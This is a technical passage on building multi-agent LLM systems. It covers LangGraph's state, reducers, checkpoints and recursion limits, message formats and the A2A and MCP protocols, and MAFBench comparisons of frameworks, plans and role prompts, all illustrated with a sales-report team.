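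Code in a Flow can depend on a model's opinion in a less obvious way. Two sample routers in the same rules send work down one path if a confidence score is above 0.7 or 0.8. In the rules' sample research format, the model fills in this score, so a wrong answer with a high score could take the path meant for reliable answers. Another sample catches an error inside a step, records the failure in the state and returns nothing. The next step still runs and has to check the record. If a sales Flow handled a failed database query this way and the writing step skipped the check, the writer would start its paragraph with no figures.

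## LangGraph: steps in a graph with shared state

LangGraph structures every application like a CrewAI Flow, in which the developer's code sets the path and the steps share a record. The developer writes the steps, connects them into a graph and declares what the shared record contains. As in a Flow, a step can be anything from ordinary code to a whole agent, so LangGraph can produce a fixed workflow, a team with a manager or a mixture of the two.

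### State, nodes and edges

The shared record, or state, is a set of named values. In the sales team, the names (keys) might be note, excluded, draft and verdict. A node is a function that reads the state, does some work and returns an update with only the keys that change. An edge connects one node to another and determines what runs next.

The developer compiles a graph before running it. Compiling checks the graph's structure, for example by looking for nodes that nothing connects to, but doesn't check the content of the state. The developer can also have the library validate the types of the values in the state, although LangChain recommends faster formats that declare the types without checking them.

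Steps can share the state without sharing a context window. The editor's function can read every key, but the model it calls receives only the text that the function puts in the prompt.

### How a super-step works

LangGraph takes its execution cycle from Pregel, Google's system for large-scale computation on graphs. Each cycle, called a super-step, has three phases. In the plan phase, LangGraph selects the nodes whose inputs changed in the previous cycle. In the execution phase, it runs them in parallel until all have finished, one fails or time runs out. In the update phase, it merges their updates into the state. The cycle repeats until no node is left to run or the program reaches a limit.

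Let *s*ₖ be the state at the start of super-step *k*. Each selected node *i* computes an update *u*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(*s*ₖ), and the library merges these updates into *s*ₖ to produce *s*ₖ₊₁. Every node in the super-step starts from the same *s*ₖ, so none has access to the others' updates. For example, if two research agents working in parallel produce conflicting figures, neither can detect the conflict, and a later node has to compare them. In AutoGen's group chat, the second agent would already have received the first one's message.

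*Building LangGraph* (Campos, 2025) explains how the library decides when to run each node. It stores each key in a channel, which has a current value and a version number, and runs a node when a channel that the node subscribes to has a newer version than the one the node last read. Each node works on its own copy of the state. The library then applies the updates in an order that doesn't depend on which node finished first, so differences in speed can't change the result. An early precursor of LangGraph had no such rule, and nodes that ran concurrently gave unpredictable results.

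Campos also explains why the team didn't build on existing software. Many workflow systems accept only graphs without loops, whereas an agent needs to go back and try again. Systems that save the progress of long-running programs came closer to what the team needed, but they couldn't stream partial output to the user, added delays between steps and slowed down as the history grew.

### When two nodes write to one key

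A reducer is the function that merges an update into a channel. It takes the channel's current value and the update, and returns the channel's new value. Without a reducer, the update replaces the current value.

Suppose the sales team has one researcher for home sales and another for exports, and both write to a key named findings, which starts as an empty list. If the home researcher returns ["home sales rose 6%"] and the export researcher returns ["exports fell 2%"] in the same super-step, the run stops with an error. This happens even though LangChain's documentation describes the default as "last-write-wins", which suggests that one finding would overwrite the other. According to LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE*, the library has no way to determine how to combine the two values. The documented fix is to declare the key with Python's operator.add as its reducer, which joins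 the lists.

| Arrangement | Reducer | Value of findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both nodes in one super-step | None | No new value; the run stops with an error |
| Both nodes in one super-step | Appends | ["home sales rose 6%", "exports fell 2%"] |
| Home first, exports in the next super-step | None | ["exports fell 2%"] |
| Home first, exports in the next super-step | Appends | ["home sales rose 6%", "exports fell 2%"] |

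The third row is the most dangerous case because the export researcher's update replaces the home figure without an error. The library raises none because replacing an old value is normal behaviour. A developer who responds to the parallel error by running the nodes one after the other would remove the error but lose the home figure.

The JavaScript version of LangGraph does let parallel nodes overwrite each other's values in one case. LangChain's *Graph API overview* describes a type of value that the library never saves to disk, for uses such as temporary caches. Parallel writes to it raise an error by default, but if the developer turns that protection off, LangGraph keeps the last write.

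An appending reducer keeps the old contents of a list, even when a step returns an empty one. If the home researcher later corrects 6% to 5%, the list holds both figures, and the writer's model may use either. LangChain provides an Overwrite instruction for replacing the whole value. For conversations, it recommends a reducer that gives each message an identifier, so that an edited message replaces the original.

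### Checkpoints and repeated side effects

LangGraph can save a checkpoint after each super-step. According to Campos, the checkpoint contains the channel values, their versions and the versions each node has seen. That is enough to resume the run on another machine, days or months later. The developer has to turn this feature on by supplying a storage component and must also give each run an identifier, according to LangChain's page on durable execution.

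The library doesn't save progress within a node, so if a node fails and is retried, or the program crashes and resumes, that node starts again from its first line. For example, a final node in the sales graph might email the report to a director and then record the delivery in a database. If the database connection fails after the email has gone out, a retry sends the email again. LangChain notes that the library discards the state updates from a failed attempt, so the state would show only one successful delivery even though the director received two emails.

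Pausing for a person has the same effect, because the code before the pause runs again when the person replies. A node that emails a draft to the director and then waits for approval will send the draft a second time. A node that calls a model before the pause will call it again, and may get a different paragraph from the one the director approved.

Operations in a node therefore need to be idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Sending an email is not idempotent, unlike setting a state key to "sent". One remedy is to attach an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the email provider recognise and ignore a repeated request. This works only if the provider supports such keys and the retry uses the same one. A random key generated inside the sending node would change on the retry, so the developer can instead build the key from values already in the state, such as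 the company and the year, or create it in an earlier node so that a checkpoint preserves it.

Developers can also wrap an operation in a task. The library stores the task's result once it completes, so a rerun of the node can skip it. Neither measure covers every case. For example, an email provider may send a message but lose its connection before confirming. LangChain advises treating the outcome as unknown and checking with the provider before doing anything else.

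Some actions need undoing rather than repeating. *Fault Tolerance in LangGraph* (Long and Runkle, 2026) describes a graph that reserves a seat on a flight, takes payment and issues a ticket. If a step still fails after its retries, the graph moves to a "compensate" node, which undoes the earlier steps in reverse order. Long and Runkle say the node should also undo the failed step, since that step may have taken effect, but their sample code doesn't do this. It records a failed payment as "FAILED:process_payment", but the compensate node looks for the exact entry "process_payment". If the payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, the code would release the seat without refunding the customer.

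### Conditional edges, Send and Command

A normal edge always leads to the same node. A conditional edge works like a router in a CrewAI Flow. It calls a function that reads the state and returns the next node, or several nodes to run in parallel. For instance, after the editor runs, this function could return "write" if the verdict is "rewrite" and "send" if it is "approve".

Send runs the same node several times in parallel and gives each copy only its own input, not the whole state. A sales graph could query the list of regions and then use Send to start one researcher per region, so the developer doesn't need to know the number of regions beforehand. If the list leaves out a region, no researcher runs for it, and LangGraph would not normally raise an error.

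Command lets a node update the state and choose the next node in one return value. LangChain recommends it when the choice depends on work the node has just done, and conditional edges for routing alone. LangChain also warns against giving a node both a Command route and a normal edge, because the graph still follows the normal edge.

In the sales graph, the developer might draw a normal edge from the editor to the node that emails the report, and later have the editor return a Command that routes to the writer when the draft needs work. If the editor rejected a draft, the writer and the email node would both run in the next super-step. The director would receive the rejected draft while the writer was correcting it, and probably a second email once the editor approved the new version. The run could still end normally, because every node would have done what its code specifies.

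### The recursion limit and runaway loops

The recursion limit is the maximum number of super-steps in one run. When a run exceeds it, LangGraph stops with an error. The default was 25 in LangChain's documentation from August 2025 and in source code quoted in the forum thread *Best practices for parallel nodes (fanouts)*. The Python default rose to 10,000 in version 1.0.6 and to 10,007 in version 1.1.4. The JavaScript default is still 25.

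The old limit interrupted legitimate work as well as loops. LangChain's troubleshooting page says that complex graphs can reach the limit without looping, and advises developers who didn't expect many steps to look for a cycle. Raising the limit didn't always work. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf set it to 100, which worked on a local machine, but the same program stopped at 25 on LangChain's hosting service.

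The higher default matters most for unintended loops, such as when the editor in the sales graph never approves a draft. Each rewrite takes two super-steps, one for the writer and one for the editor, so the run would stop after about 12 rewrites under the old default. With the current default, it could continue for about 5,000 rewrites, or about 10,000 model calls.

The number of tokens a loop uses depends on how the state grows. If every agent appends a 200-token message to a shared list and sends the whole list to its model, a context window of a million tokens fills up after 5,000 messages. By then the agents have processed about 2.5 billion tokens. If each new draft replaces the last, the prompts stay short and the loop can run until it reaches its limit.

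The limit counts super-steps, so it doesn't cap model calls or spending. Nodes that run in parallel share a super-step, and one node can make many calls. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a developer logged 17 model calls and 60 tool calls in a run that stayed within a limit of 50. If the model requested several tools at a time and they ran in parallel, the run could have taken as few as 33 super-steps.

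A developer who wants a loop to stop early therefore has to set a lower recursion limit or count the rewrites in the state. Reaching the recursion limit ends the run with an error, whereas a conditional edge that checks the count can send the best draft to a person after three attempts. A node can also read how many super-steps remain and finish before the run reaches the limit.

### Hierarchies built from graphs

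LangGraph has no built-in manager that every team must use. LangChain's *Multi-agent* describes several ways to arrange agents on top of it.

With subagents, a main agent delegates by calling other agents as tools and getting their results back. The subagents start fresh each time, like CrewAI's workers, so they depend on what the main agent passes to them. With handoffs, a tool call changes the state value that determines which agent is active, and the new agent stays active for the user's next message. A router classifies the request, sends it to one or more specialists and combines their answers. LangChain also lists skills, in which a single agent loads specialised instructions when it needs them.

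LangChain compares the four on three small requests: to buy a coffee, to buy a coffee again in the same conversation, and to compare three programming languages, each with about 2,000 tokens of documentation.

| Pattern | Buy coffee | Buy coffee again | Compare three languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents | 4 calls | 4 more calls | 5 calls, about 9,000 tokens |
| Handoffs | 3 calls | 2 more calls | At least 7 calls and 14,000 tokens |
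| Skills | 3 calls | 2 more calls | 3 calls, about 15,000 tokens |
| Router | 3 calls | 3 more calls | 5 calls, about 9,000 tokens |

Subagents need a fourth call for the coffee request because the result goes back through the main agent. When the request is repeated, handoffs save a call because the coffee agent is still active. For the question about languages, subagents and routers can consult three specialists in parallel, each with only its own documentation. Handoffs have to consult the specialists one at a time. An agent with skills keeps all 6,000 tokens of documentation in its context window for every later call.

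These figures describe ideal runs in which every call goes to the right place, and they don't measure the quality of the answers. LangChain states that subagents use 67% fewer tokens than skills in the third case, but its totals of 9,000 and 15,000 tokens give 40%. LangChain says on the same page that a single agent with suitable tools and instructions can often do as well as a team.

For larger hierarchies, a node can contain a whole graph. The sales team could become one node in a graph that also has a legal team and a manager, and a node inside the sales graph can use Command to move to a node in the outer graph. The outer graph's default retry rules and error handlers don't apply inside the inner graph, so a failed query there may not be retried. An unhandled error in the inner graph reaches the node that contains it, and a handler on that node can respond.

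### The sales report as a graph

Suppose the sales graph has four nodes, named research, write, edit and send. The research node stores the growth rate and the excluded regions under separate keys. The editor's prompt includes both, along with the draft. The editor's only outgoing edge is conditional and leads to either the writer or the sending node. If the writer again leaves out the region, the run goes as follows.

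| Super-step | Node | Update to the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | research | growth: "4%"; excluded: ["North"] |
| 2 | write | draft: "Sales rose 4%." |
| 3 | edit | verdict: "rewrite"; comment: "Say that the figure excludes the North." |
| 4 | write | draft: "Sales rose 4%, excluding the North." |
| 5 | edit | verdict: "approve" |
| 6 | send | delivered: true |

The run takes six model calls, two of them inside the research node. With the message lengths assumed for the group chat, the agents process about 1,650 tokens of shared material instead of 2,250, because each prompt contains only the keys that the developer chose. Also, no model rereads the conversation to pick the next speaker. If the program crashes during the fourth super-step, it can resume at the writer without querying the database again. A developer looking for the original mistake can compare the checkpoints and see that the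 region is in the state after the first super-step but missing from the draft after the second.

The editor's prompt deserves the most attention because the graph would look the same if that prompt didn't mention the excluded regions. A diagram of nodes and edges shows the order of work but not which keys each model receives, so the developer has to read the functions to find out.

None of this helps if the researcher overlooks the exclusion and returns an empty list, which is as valid here as in a CrewAI Flow. The writer accurately reports what the state contains, the editor finds nothing missing, and the graph emails the wrong report after four super-steps. Retries wouldn't help because no node has raised an error, and resuming from any checkpoint after the first super-step would reuse the same empty list.

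The developer could reduce this risk by using ordinary code to list the exclusions. After the query, the research node could compare the regions in the result with the company's full list of regions and store any that are missing. Finding the exclusions would then no longer depend on a model detecting them, although the company's list would still have to be up to date.

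## Message formats and protocols between agents

Whichever framework runs the sales team, the developer has to choose how one agent passes its work to the next. The agent can pass the full transcript, a free-text summary, a reference to a stored file, or a structured record that code checks against a schema, which declares the fields a record must have and their types. That choice is enough for agents inside one program, but agents that run on different companies' machines also need a protocol, a shared set of rules for finding each other, sending requests and reporting errors.

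### What one agent can pass to another

Suppose the researcher's session is 6,000 tokens long, mostly rows from the sales database, and ends with the 150-token note. The editor could receive that work in four ways.

| Format | Tokens the editor receives | What is lost | What code can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 6,000 | Nothing, but the exclusion is one clause among thousands of words | That the copy is exact |
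| Free-text summary | 150 | Whatever the researcher leaves out | Length, or the presence of expected words |
| Structured record | About 30 | Whatever has no field | Required fields, types and permitted values |
| Reference to a file | About 40, plus whatever the editor opens | Nothing, if the editor opens the file and nobody has moved or changed it | That the file exists and its contents are unchanged |

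The difference in token use grows with each model call, because the program resends the context window every time. An editor that makes three calls processes 18,000 tokens of transcript, compared with 450 tokens of summary. A transcript, like a LangGraph list with an appending reducer, also keeps mistakes that the researcher later corrected.

If a researcher agent sends a free-text summary that mentions no exclusions, the agent reading it can't tell whether there were none or the researcher left them out. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) point out in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that free-text messages have no formal types, so a receiving program can only count on getting roughly the expected content most of the time. They add that meaning can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. For example, "up 4% excluding the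 North" could become "up 4% in most regions" and then "up about 4%".

A structured record makes some omissions detectable, depending on the schema. If the field for excluded regions accepts only a list, an empty list passes validation whether or not the researcher checked, as in a CrewAI Flow. The developer can also allow null, defined as "not checked", and have code send back any record that contains it. The model may still return an empty list without checking, but null is now a valid alternative. The schema usually goes into the researcher's prompt, which makes the prompt longer.

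With a file reference, the program can store a checksum, a short value computed from the file's contents, to detect later changes. Developers can also combine formats, such as by sending the record with a link to the query result. The editor then reads about 70 tokens and can open the full table if something looks wrong. Requiring the editor to open it every time is safer, because a missing region often goes unnoticed.

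### Earlier designs

Researchers were designing languages for agents long before language models. KQML, from the early 1990s, and FIPA-ACL, from later that decade, label each message with its purpose, such as "request" or "inform". FIPA-ACL defines these labels in formal logic. For example, an agent may send an "inform" only if it believes the statement and intends the receiver to believe it too. In free text, "the figure excludes the North" could be a caveat to keep in the report or an implied request to find the missing data, and the receiving model has to infer which. The older labels made the purpose explicit, but they couldn't guarantee that a statement was true, because a receiver couldn't inspect the sender's beliefs.

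MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems from 2023 in which teams of agents write software, address the weaknesses of free text differently. In the MetaGPT paper, Hong and colleagues compared unrestricted conversation to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people pass it on. MetaGPT's agents instead produce the documents of a software company. A product manager writes requirements, an architect turns them into a design with data structures and interfaces, and engineers write code from the design.

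MetaGPT's agents publish these documents to a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of message its role needs and starts work once it has all of them. Agents read less than they would if every message were broadcast to everyone, but they can miss information outside their subscriptions. If the sales editor subscribed only to drafts, it would never receive the researcher's note, even though the note was in the pool.

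ChatDev's agents work in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Before answering, the second agent can ask the first for missing details, such as the exact name of a software package the code depends on. Qian and colleagues describe this brief exchange as a deliberate role reversal. CAMEL's prompts, by contrast, forbid the assistant, which carries out instructions, to give any.

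In the sales team, the writer could ask whether the 4% covers every region. That would recover the exclusion if the researcher still had its query result in context, but "sales rose 4%" gives the writer little reason to ask.

### Delegating across companies with A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for delegating work to an agent that another team or company runs. Its design treats the other agent as opaque. As Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains, the client (the program that delegates) has no access to the other agent's model, tools, memory or plan. It works with four kinds of object:

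- An **agent card** is a file at a fixed web address that describes the agent's skills, how to reach it and how to log in.
- A **task** is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history.
- A **message** is one turn in the exchange, made up of parts that can be text, raw data, a web address or structured data.
- An **artifact** is an output of the task, such as a document or an image.

A task is active while its state is "submitted" or "working". It pauses at "input required" or "authentication required", and ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". A ninth state, "unspecified", is only a placeholder that the data format requires.

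Suppose a company's manager agent delegates to a research agent run by an outside firm, which holds the company's sales data. An exchange between the two agents could go as follows.

| Step | What happens | Task state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager's program fetches the agent card and picks the first listed connection type that it supports | No task yet |
| 2 | The manager sends the message "How did our sales change last year?" | Submitted, then working |
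| 3 | The research agent asks whether that means the calendar or the financial year | Input required |
| 4 | The manager replies "calendar year", with the same task identifier | Working |
| 5 | The research agent returns an artifact named sales_growth.json, with a growth rate of 4% | Completed |

The third step makes ChatDev's clarification request a formal part of the protocol. It has the same limit, since the research agent requests clarification only when its model detects an ambiguity.

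If the manager later asks about the regions, it has to start a new task, because a finished one accepts no more messages. A2A's *Life of a Task* illustrates this with an agent that draws a sailboat and then, in a second task, a red version of it. The client's second request includes the context identifier shared by both tasks and a reference to the first task. The agent should give the new artifact the same name as the old one, but the identifier is different. The protocol leaves it to the client to record which version replaced which. A manager with two files named sales_growth.json could therefore pass the writer the uncorrected one.

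The client can follow a task by asking for its status, keeping a connection open or having the agent send notifications to a web address. Updates on an open connection must arrive in the order the agent generated them, but A2A's specification makes detecting duplicate messages optional. If the connection fails after the second step and the manager resends its question with the same message identifier, one research agent may ignore the repeat while another does the work twice.

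The specification is also inconsistent about whether the call that sends a message should wait for the task. One passage requires the call to return immediately, while another makes it wait by default until the task ends or needs input. Ghumare describes waiting as the default and a likely cause of timeouts on long jobs.

### Connecting agents to tools with MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server provides the tools, and a client runs inside the agent's program. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first requests a list of tools from the server, each with a name, a description and an input schema. The client then sends the model's tool requests to the server and returns the results.

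The server can choose from much the same formats as an agent. A result can contain text, a structured value or a link to a stored resource, and the link can include the time the resource last changed. If a tool declares an output schema, the server must return a value that fits it. Clients should validate that value, but the specification doesn't require them to.

A tool call can fail because the request is invalid, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or because an error occurs while the tool runs, such as a date being out of range. The server reports the second kind of error in an ordinary result with an error flag, so the model can correct its input and try again. A framework that ignored the flag could report a failed call as a success, as CrewAI once did.

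The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, which let a server remember earlier calls on the same connection. A server that needs to remember them now returns a handle, such as a shopping-basket number, and the model includes it in later calls. The project's release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) presents this as an improvement because the handle is visible to the model, which can pass it between tools. However, the model also has to copy the right handle. An unknown or expired handle should produce an error, but if the agent has access to two companies' sales data, the handle for the wrong company would work normally.

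The same version removed redelivery of lost messages. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), a client whose connection breaks before the result arrives must resend the call as a new request. If the tool had already emailed the report, the second request could email it again, just as retrying a LangGraph node could.

The main difference between MCP and A2A is that an MCP client calls a named function with declared inputs, while an A2A client describes a job and lets another agent decide how to do it. Task duration no longer clearly distinguishes the two protocols, because MCP now has an official extension for long-running tasks and a result type for requesting more input from the client.

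One job often uses both A2A and MCP. In the sales exchange, the research agent would receive the question over A2A and query the database over MCP. The query result might list the excluded region while the artifact the agent returns omits it. The manager agent's developer would see only the artifact in the trace, because the MCP call took place inside the other firm.

### Versions, governance and support

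Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, that June. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also hosts MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). MCP names its versions by date, and version 2026-07-28 replaced 2025-11-25. Under a new policy, features stay in the MCP specification for at least twelve months after the project marks them for removal.

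According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Google's Agent Development Kit and agent platforms from Microsoft and Amazon support A2A. The Mastra framework implements both the client and server sides, as its co-founder describes in *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* (Bhagwat, 2026). The A2A project lists LangGraph and CrewAI among the platforms whose agents it can connect. This means a connection is possible, but developers still need to check which A2A version a given release supports. The MCP project maintains libraries in TypeScript, Python, Go and C#, and LangChain and CrewAI offer adapters that present MCP tools to their agents as ordinary tools.

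Version mismatches in A2A usually interrupt work with an error that a developer can see. A request without a version header counts as version 0.3, and an agent that supports only 1.0 must reject it. Version 1.0 servers also reject message sequences that 0.3 servers accepted, such as a status update sent before the task exists.

### Four guarantees

Developers can set four separate requirements for a message: it arrives, it parses (a program can read its structure), it is complete and current, and it is true. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put messages that never arrive and out-of-date messages in separate categories, but group unreadable and incomplete messages together. They note that a message can remain readable while its contents are incomplete, out of date or altered. In their experiments, 76.2% of the failures that followed partly delivered messages gave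 no immediate signal.

| Format or protocol | Arrived | Parses | Complete and current | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | No | No fixed structure to check | Complete up to the moment of copying | No |
| Free-text summary | No | No fixed structure to check | No | No |
| Structured record | No | Yes, if code checks the schema | Only that required fields are present | No |
| Reference to a file | Only that the file is there when opened | Depends on the file | A checksum detects changes | No |
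| A2A | Replies and task states confirm it; duplicates are possible | Yes, for the protocol's own objects | Updates in order; artifact versions left to the client | No |
| MCP | A reply confirms it; a lost reply means a new request | Yes, and results too if the tool has an output schema | Freshness hints for lists and stored resources, but not for tool results | No |

In the A2A exchange, suppose the artifact contains a growth rate of 4 and an empty list of excluded regions, although the figure leaves out the North. The task reaches "completed" and the manager receives the file. The file is valid JSON, with every required field present and of the right type, so it parses and passes a check for completeness. But the list should include the North, and because it doesn't, the writer will report 4% as growth for the whole company.

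In a free-text note that read only "sales rose 4%", the same mistake would have been an omission. But the schema required a value for exclusions, so the record states that there are none. A reader is likely to trust that statement more than a note that doesn't mention exclusions.

A tool result can match its schema and still contain a wrong value. MCP's documentation includes a weather tool whose schema defines temperature as a number and describes it as being in Celsius. Another example on the same page reports 72°F. If a server put 72 in the Celsius field, the result would pass validation, because the unit appears only in a description that the validator doesn't interpret.

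Checks on meaning therefore need information from outside the message. Code needs a list of the expected regions to check whether the sales record is complete. It needs to compare when the query ran with when the data last changed to check whether the record is current. Zhou and colleagues' formal model of a message includes fields for version and time, as well as the sender, receiver and content. Checking whether the 4% figure is true requires the sales data itself or a source independent of the researcher.

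A2A 1.0 also introduced signed agent cards, which let a client confirm cryptographically who published a card. A valid signature shows that the manager has reached the right firm's research agent, but that agent can still return the wrong growth rate.

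## Benchmarks that fix the model and vary the framework

A developer choosing between CrewAI, LangGraph and AutoGen needs to know how much their differences matter. To measure this, researchers give several frameworks the same model and tasks, or keep everything fixed except one part, such as the agents' roles. Orogat and colleagues did both with MAFBench, a suite that combines existing tests of planning, memory, specialist roles and coordination with a measurement of the time each framework adds. They ran most configurations only once, so small differences in their results may be due to chance.

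### The cost of a single call

The researchers measured each framework's own overhead by having it answer "What is 2+2?" 50 times with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They recorded the total time and how much of it was spent outside the model call.

| Framework | Median time (ms) | Time outside the model call (ms) | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct call) | 495 | – | 30 |
| LangGraph | 548 | 1.7 | 14 |
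| CrewAI | 741 | 16.5 | 168 |
| Agno | 902 | 365 | 14 |
| AutoGen | 964 | 5.9 | 26 |
| Concordia | 30,564 | 28,643 | 3,150 |

AutoGen took almost twice as long as a direct call, but its own code accounted for only about 6 milliseconds. The program spent the rest of the time waiting for the model, so the median times are a poor guide to each library's efficiency. Apart from Agno, the general-purpose frameworks added very little time.

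Concordia, a framework for simulating social groups, took about 60 times as long as a direct call. Its "game master" interprets each agent's action and determines how it affects a shared world. Orogat and colleagues built a minimal version of this design, in which ordinary code updates the world, and it took 522 milliseconds. The delay therefore comes from Concordia's implementation rather than the idea of a shared world. Orogat and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the game master's use of the model, but their breakdown shows that more than 90% of the time was spent outside model calls, so most of it must come from Concordia's other work, such as running loops and saving state.

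Adding two numbers takes one agent and one call, so this test doesn't measure the overhead of cooperation. In the earlier trip-planning job, which is more informative, CrewAI needed seven model calls to LangGraph's four and used far more input tokens. At 16.5 milliseconds per call, CrewAI's own code would add only about a tenth of a second over seven calls, so the extra calls and longer prompts matter far more. The minimal shared-world program also needed four calls but used 296 input tokens to LangGraph's 138, because it sent every agent the state of the world, while LangGraph sent each step only what that step needed.

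The trip is a single task with one set-up per framework. A LangGraph team with a manager would also need extra calls. The model affects the result too. Claude Opus 5, unlike gpt-4o-mini, called its tool even when the prompt described the tool as optional.

### Plans in a required format

CrewAI can ask the model for a plan before a task, require the plan to fit a schema, and add it to the task description. Orogat and colleagues compared this feature with no plan and with a free-text plan that they inserted themselves. The same model wrote the plan and the answer. They tested ten models on school arithmetic (the GSM8K benchmark), common-sense questions and 100 harder problems from the MATH benchmark.

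| Model and test | No plan | CrewAI's plan | Free-text plan | Questions where output broke CrewAI's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, common sense | 69.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH | 80% | 48% | 76% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 25% | 24% | 37% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH | 86% | 60% | 84% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, arithmetic | 94.2% | 80.7% | 78.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, MATH | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0% |

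Qwen-7B and GPT-OSS-20B each lost 32 percentage points of accuracy with CrewAI's plan. Both models often returned plans that the library couldn't parse, and both did much better with free text, which didn't require a set format. The researchers conclude that formatting failures, rather than errors in reasoning, are the main cause of lost accuracy in models below the frontier. Drops of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, since accuracy varied by at most 4.1 points when the researchers repeated the MATH test five times on four of the models.

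GPT-4.1 doesn't fit that conclusion. With CrewAI's plan, it lost 26 points on MATH even though it never broke the format. On arithmetic it did even worse with a free-text plan than with CrewAI's, so having a plan at all seems to have hurt. On MATH it lost only two points with the free-text plan, which suggests that something about CrewAI's plan did harm even when the library could read it. By contrast, gpt-4o-mini gained about four points on arithmetic with CrewAI's plan.

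Three more recent models, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, never broke the format. CrewAI's plan hardly changed their accuracy, with the largest loss being 2.9 points, for Opus 5 on common sense. But the plan made GPT-5.6 take 2.5 to 4 times as long and Opus 5 take 9 to 15 times as long. These models already answered most of the questions correctly, so a plan could not improve their accuracy much. The test didn't include work such as a change across twenty code files, which might benefit from a plan.

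For the sales team, the result means that a researcher agent running on a small model may understand a query but still fail to produce a valid record in the required format. CrewAI's recent change to rework mismatched JSON could reduce such failures if it also applies to plans.

### Job titles and expert procedures

In frameworks such as CrewAI, the developer assigns each agent a role. Orogat and colleagues tested whether a job title improves the work by having gpt-4o-mini write machine-learning programs for five datasets, then running the programs and scoring their predictions. The prompt contained either no role or one of four titles: data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer.

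They then tried adding the model's own plan, expert instructions, or a tool that describes the data. The table gives F1 scores for the four classification datasets. F1 combines the share of predictions for a class that are correct with the share of that class's cases that the program finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| Dataset | No role | "Data Scientist" | Expert procedure, no role | Data tool, no role |
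|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.3 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

None of the titles changed a score by more than half a point, and a self-written plan didn't help either. Expert procedure made a large difference on three of these datasets, even without a title. On the fifth dataset, where the program predicted a number, neither titles nor procedure reduced the error.

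On Yelp, where the task was to predict star ratings, the procedure scored a perfect 100 with each of the four titles. That is suspicious for predictions of people's opinions. One column of the data may have revealed the rating, and the procedure may have led the model to use it. The gain on Volkert, from 65.3 to 94.6, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on a perfect score.

The data tool raised the score on WiFi but lowered it on EU-IT. With the tool, titles did seem to matter, and WiFi scores ranged from 62.0 without a title to 78.6 with the researcher title. But each combination ran only once, so the titles may not have caused the difference.

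A developer of the sales team could apply this by keeping the researcher's title and adding a procedure, such as "compare the regions in the result with the full list of regions". The title is still useful in CrewAI because a manager has to supply it when delegating to that agent.

Later research on role prompts found more mixed results. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave gpt-4o-mini 1,140 open-ended questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers on a five-point scale. The average score was 4.39 with no role and 4.37 with a generic expert role, similar to MAFBench's finding of no effect. When a second model picked the most suitable of 38 detailed expert roles, the depth score rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and the clarity score fell from 4.90 to 4.55, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. These roles slightly improved answers when the user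 wanted advice but made them worse when the user wanted an explanation.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), Hu, Rostami and Thomason found clearer harm from personas. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. The researchers suggest that the persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. Expert personas did improve the format and tone of written answers. On one benchmark, a "safety monitor" persona also raised a model's refusal rate for attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%.

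Most of the models Hu and colleagues name are small open ones, so these effects may differ in size on larger models. The long personas in their study are closer to a CrewAI backstory than a bare job title is. It would therefore be sensible to test a factual researcher agent with and without its backstory.

Evidence on stronger models is scarce. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared two ways of assigning roles in a team of 16 agents. In one, a coordinator assigned the roles and the other agents worked in parallel. In the other, the agents worked in a fixed order and each chose its own role. Teams whose agents chose their own roles scored 12% to 14% higher with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, all in use in early 2026. However, each agent in the fixed order could also read the finished work of the agents before it, which the parallel workers couldn't do. This extra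 information may explain more of the difference in scores than the choice of role does.

A separate test with eight agents compared letting agents choose their roles with giving them fixed ones. With chosen roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose slightly, from 0.574 to 0.594 out of 1, while GLM-5's fell from 0.574 to 0.519. A language model scored both tests. Neither test isolates the effect of a job title, so the evidence for MAFBench's result on titles still comes mainly from gpt-4o-mini.

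### Connections between agents

For the topology test, Orogat and colleagues used their own program to connect the agents instead of any framework's communication features. Agents exchanged messages in rounds, and only with their direct neighbours. The teams had 4, 8, 16, 50 or 100 agents and worked on five puzzles:

- **Colouring:** each agent picks a colour that none of its neighbours has.
- **Matching:** agents pair up with a neighbour.
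- **Vertex cover:** the team selects as few agents as possible so that every connection has a selected agent at one end.
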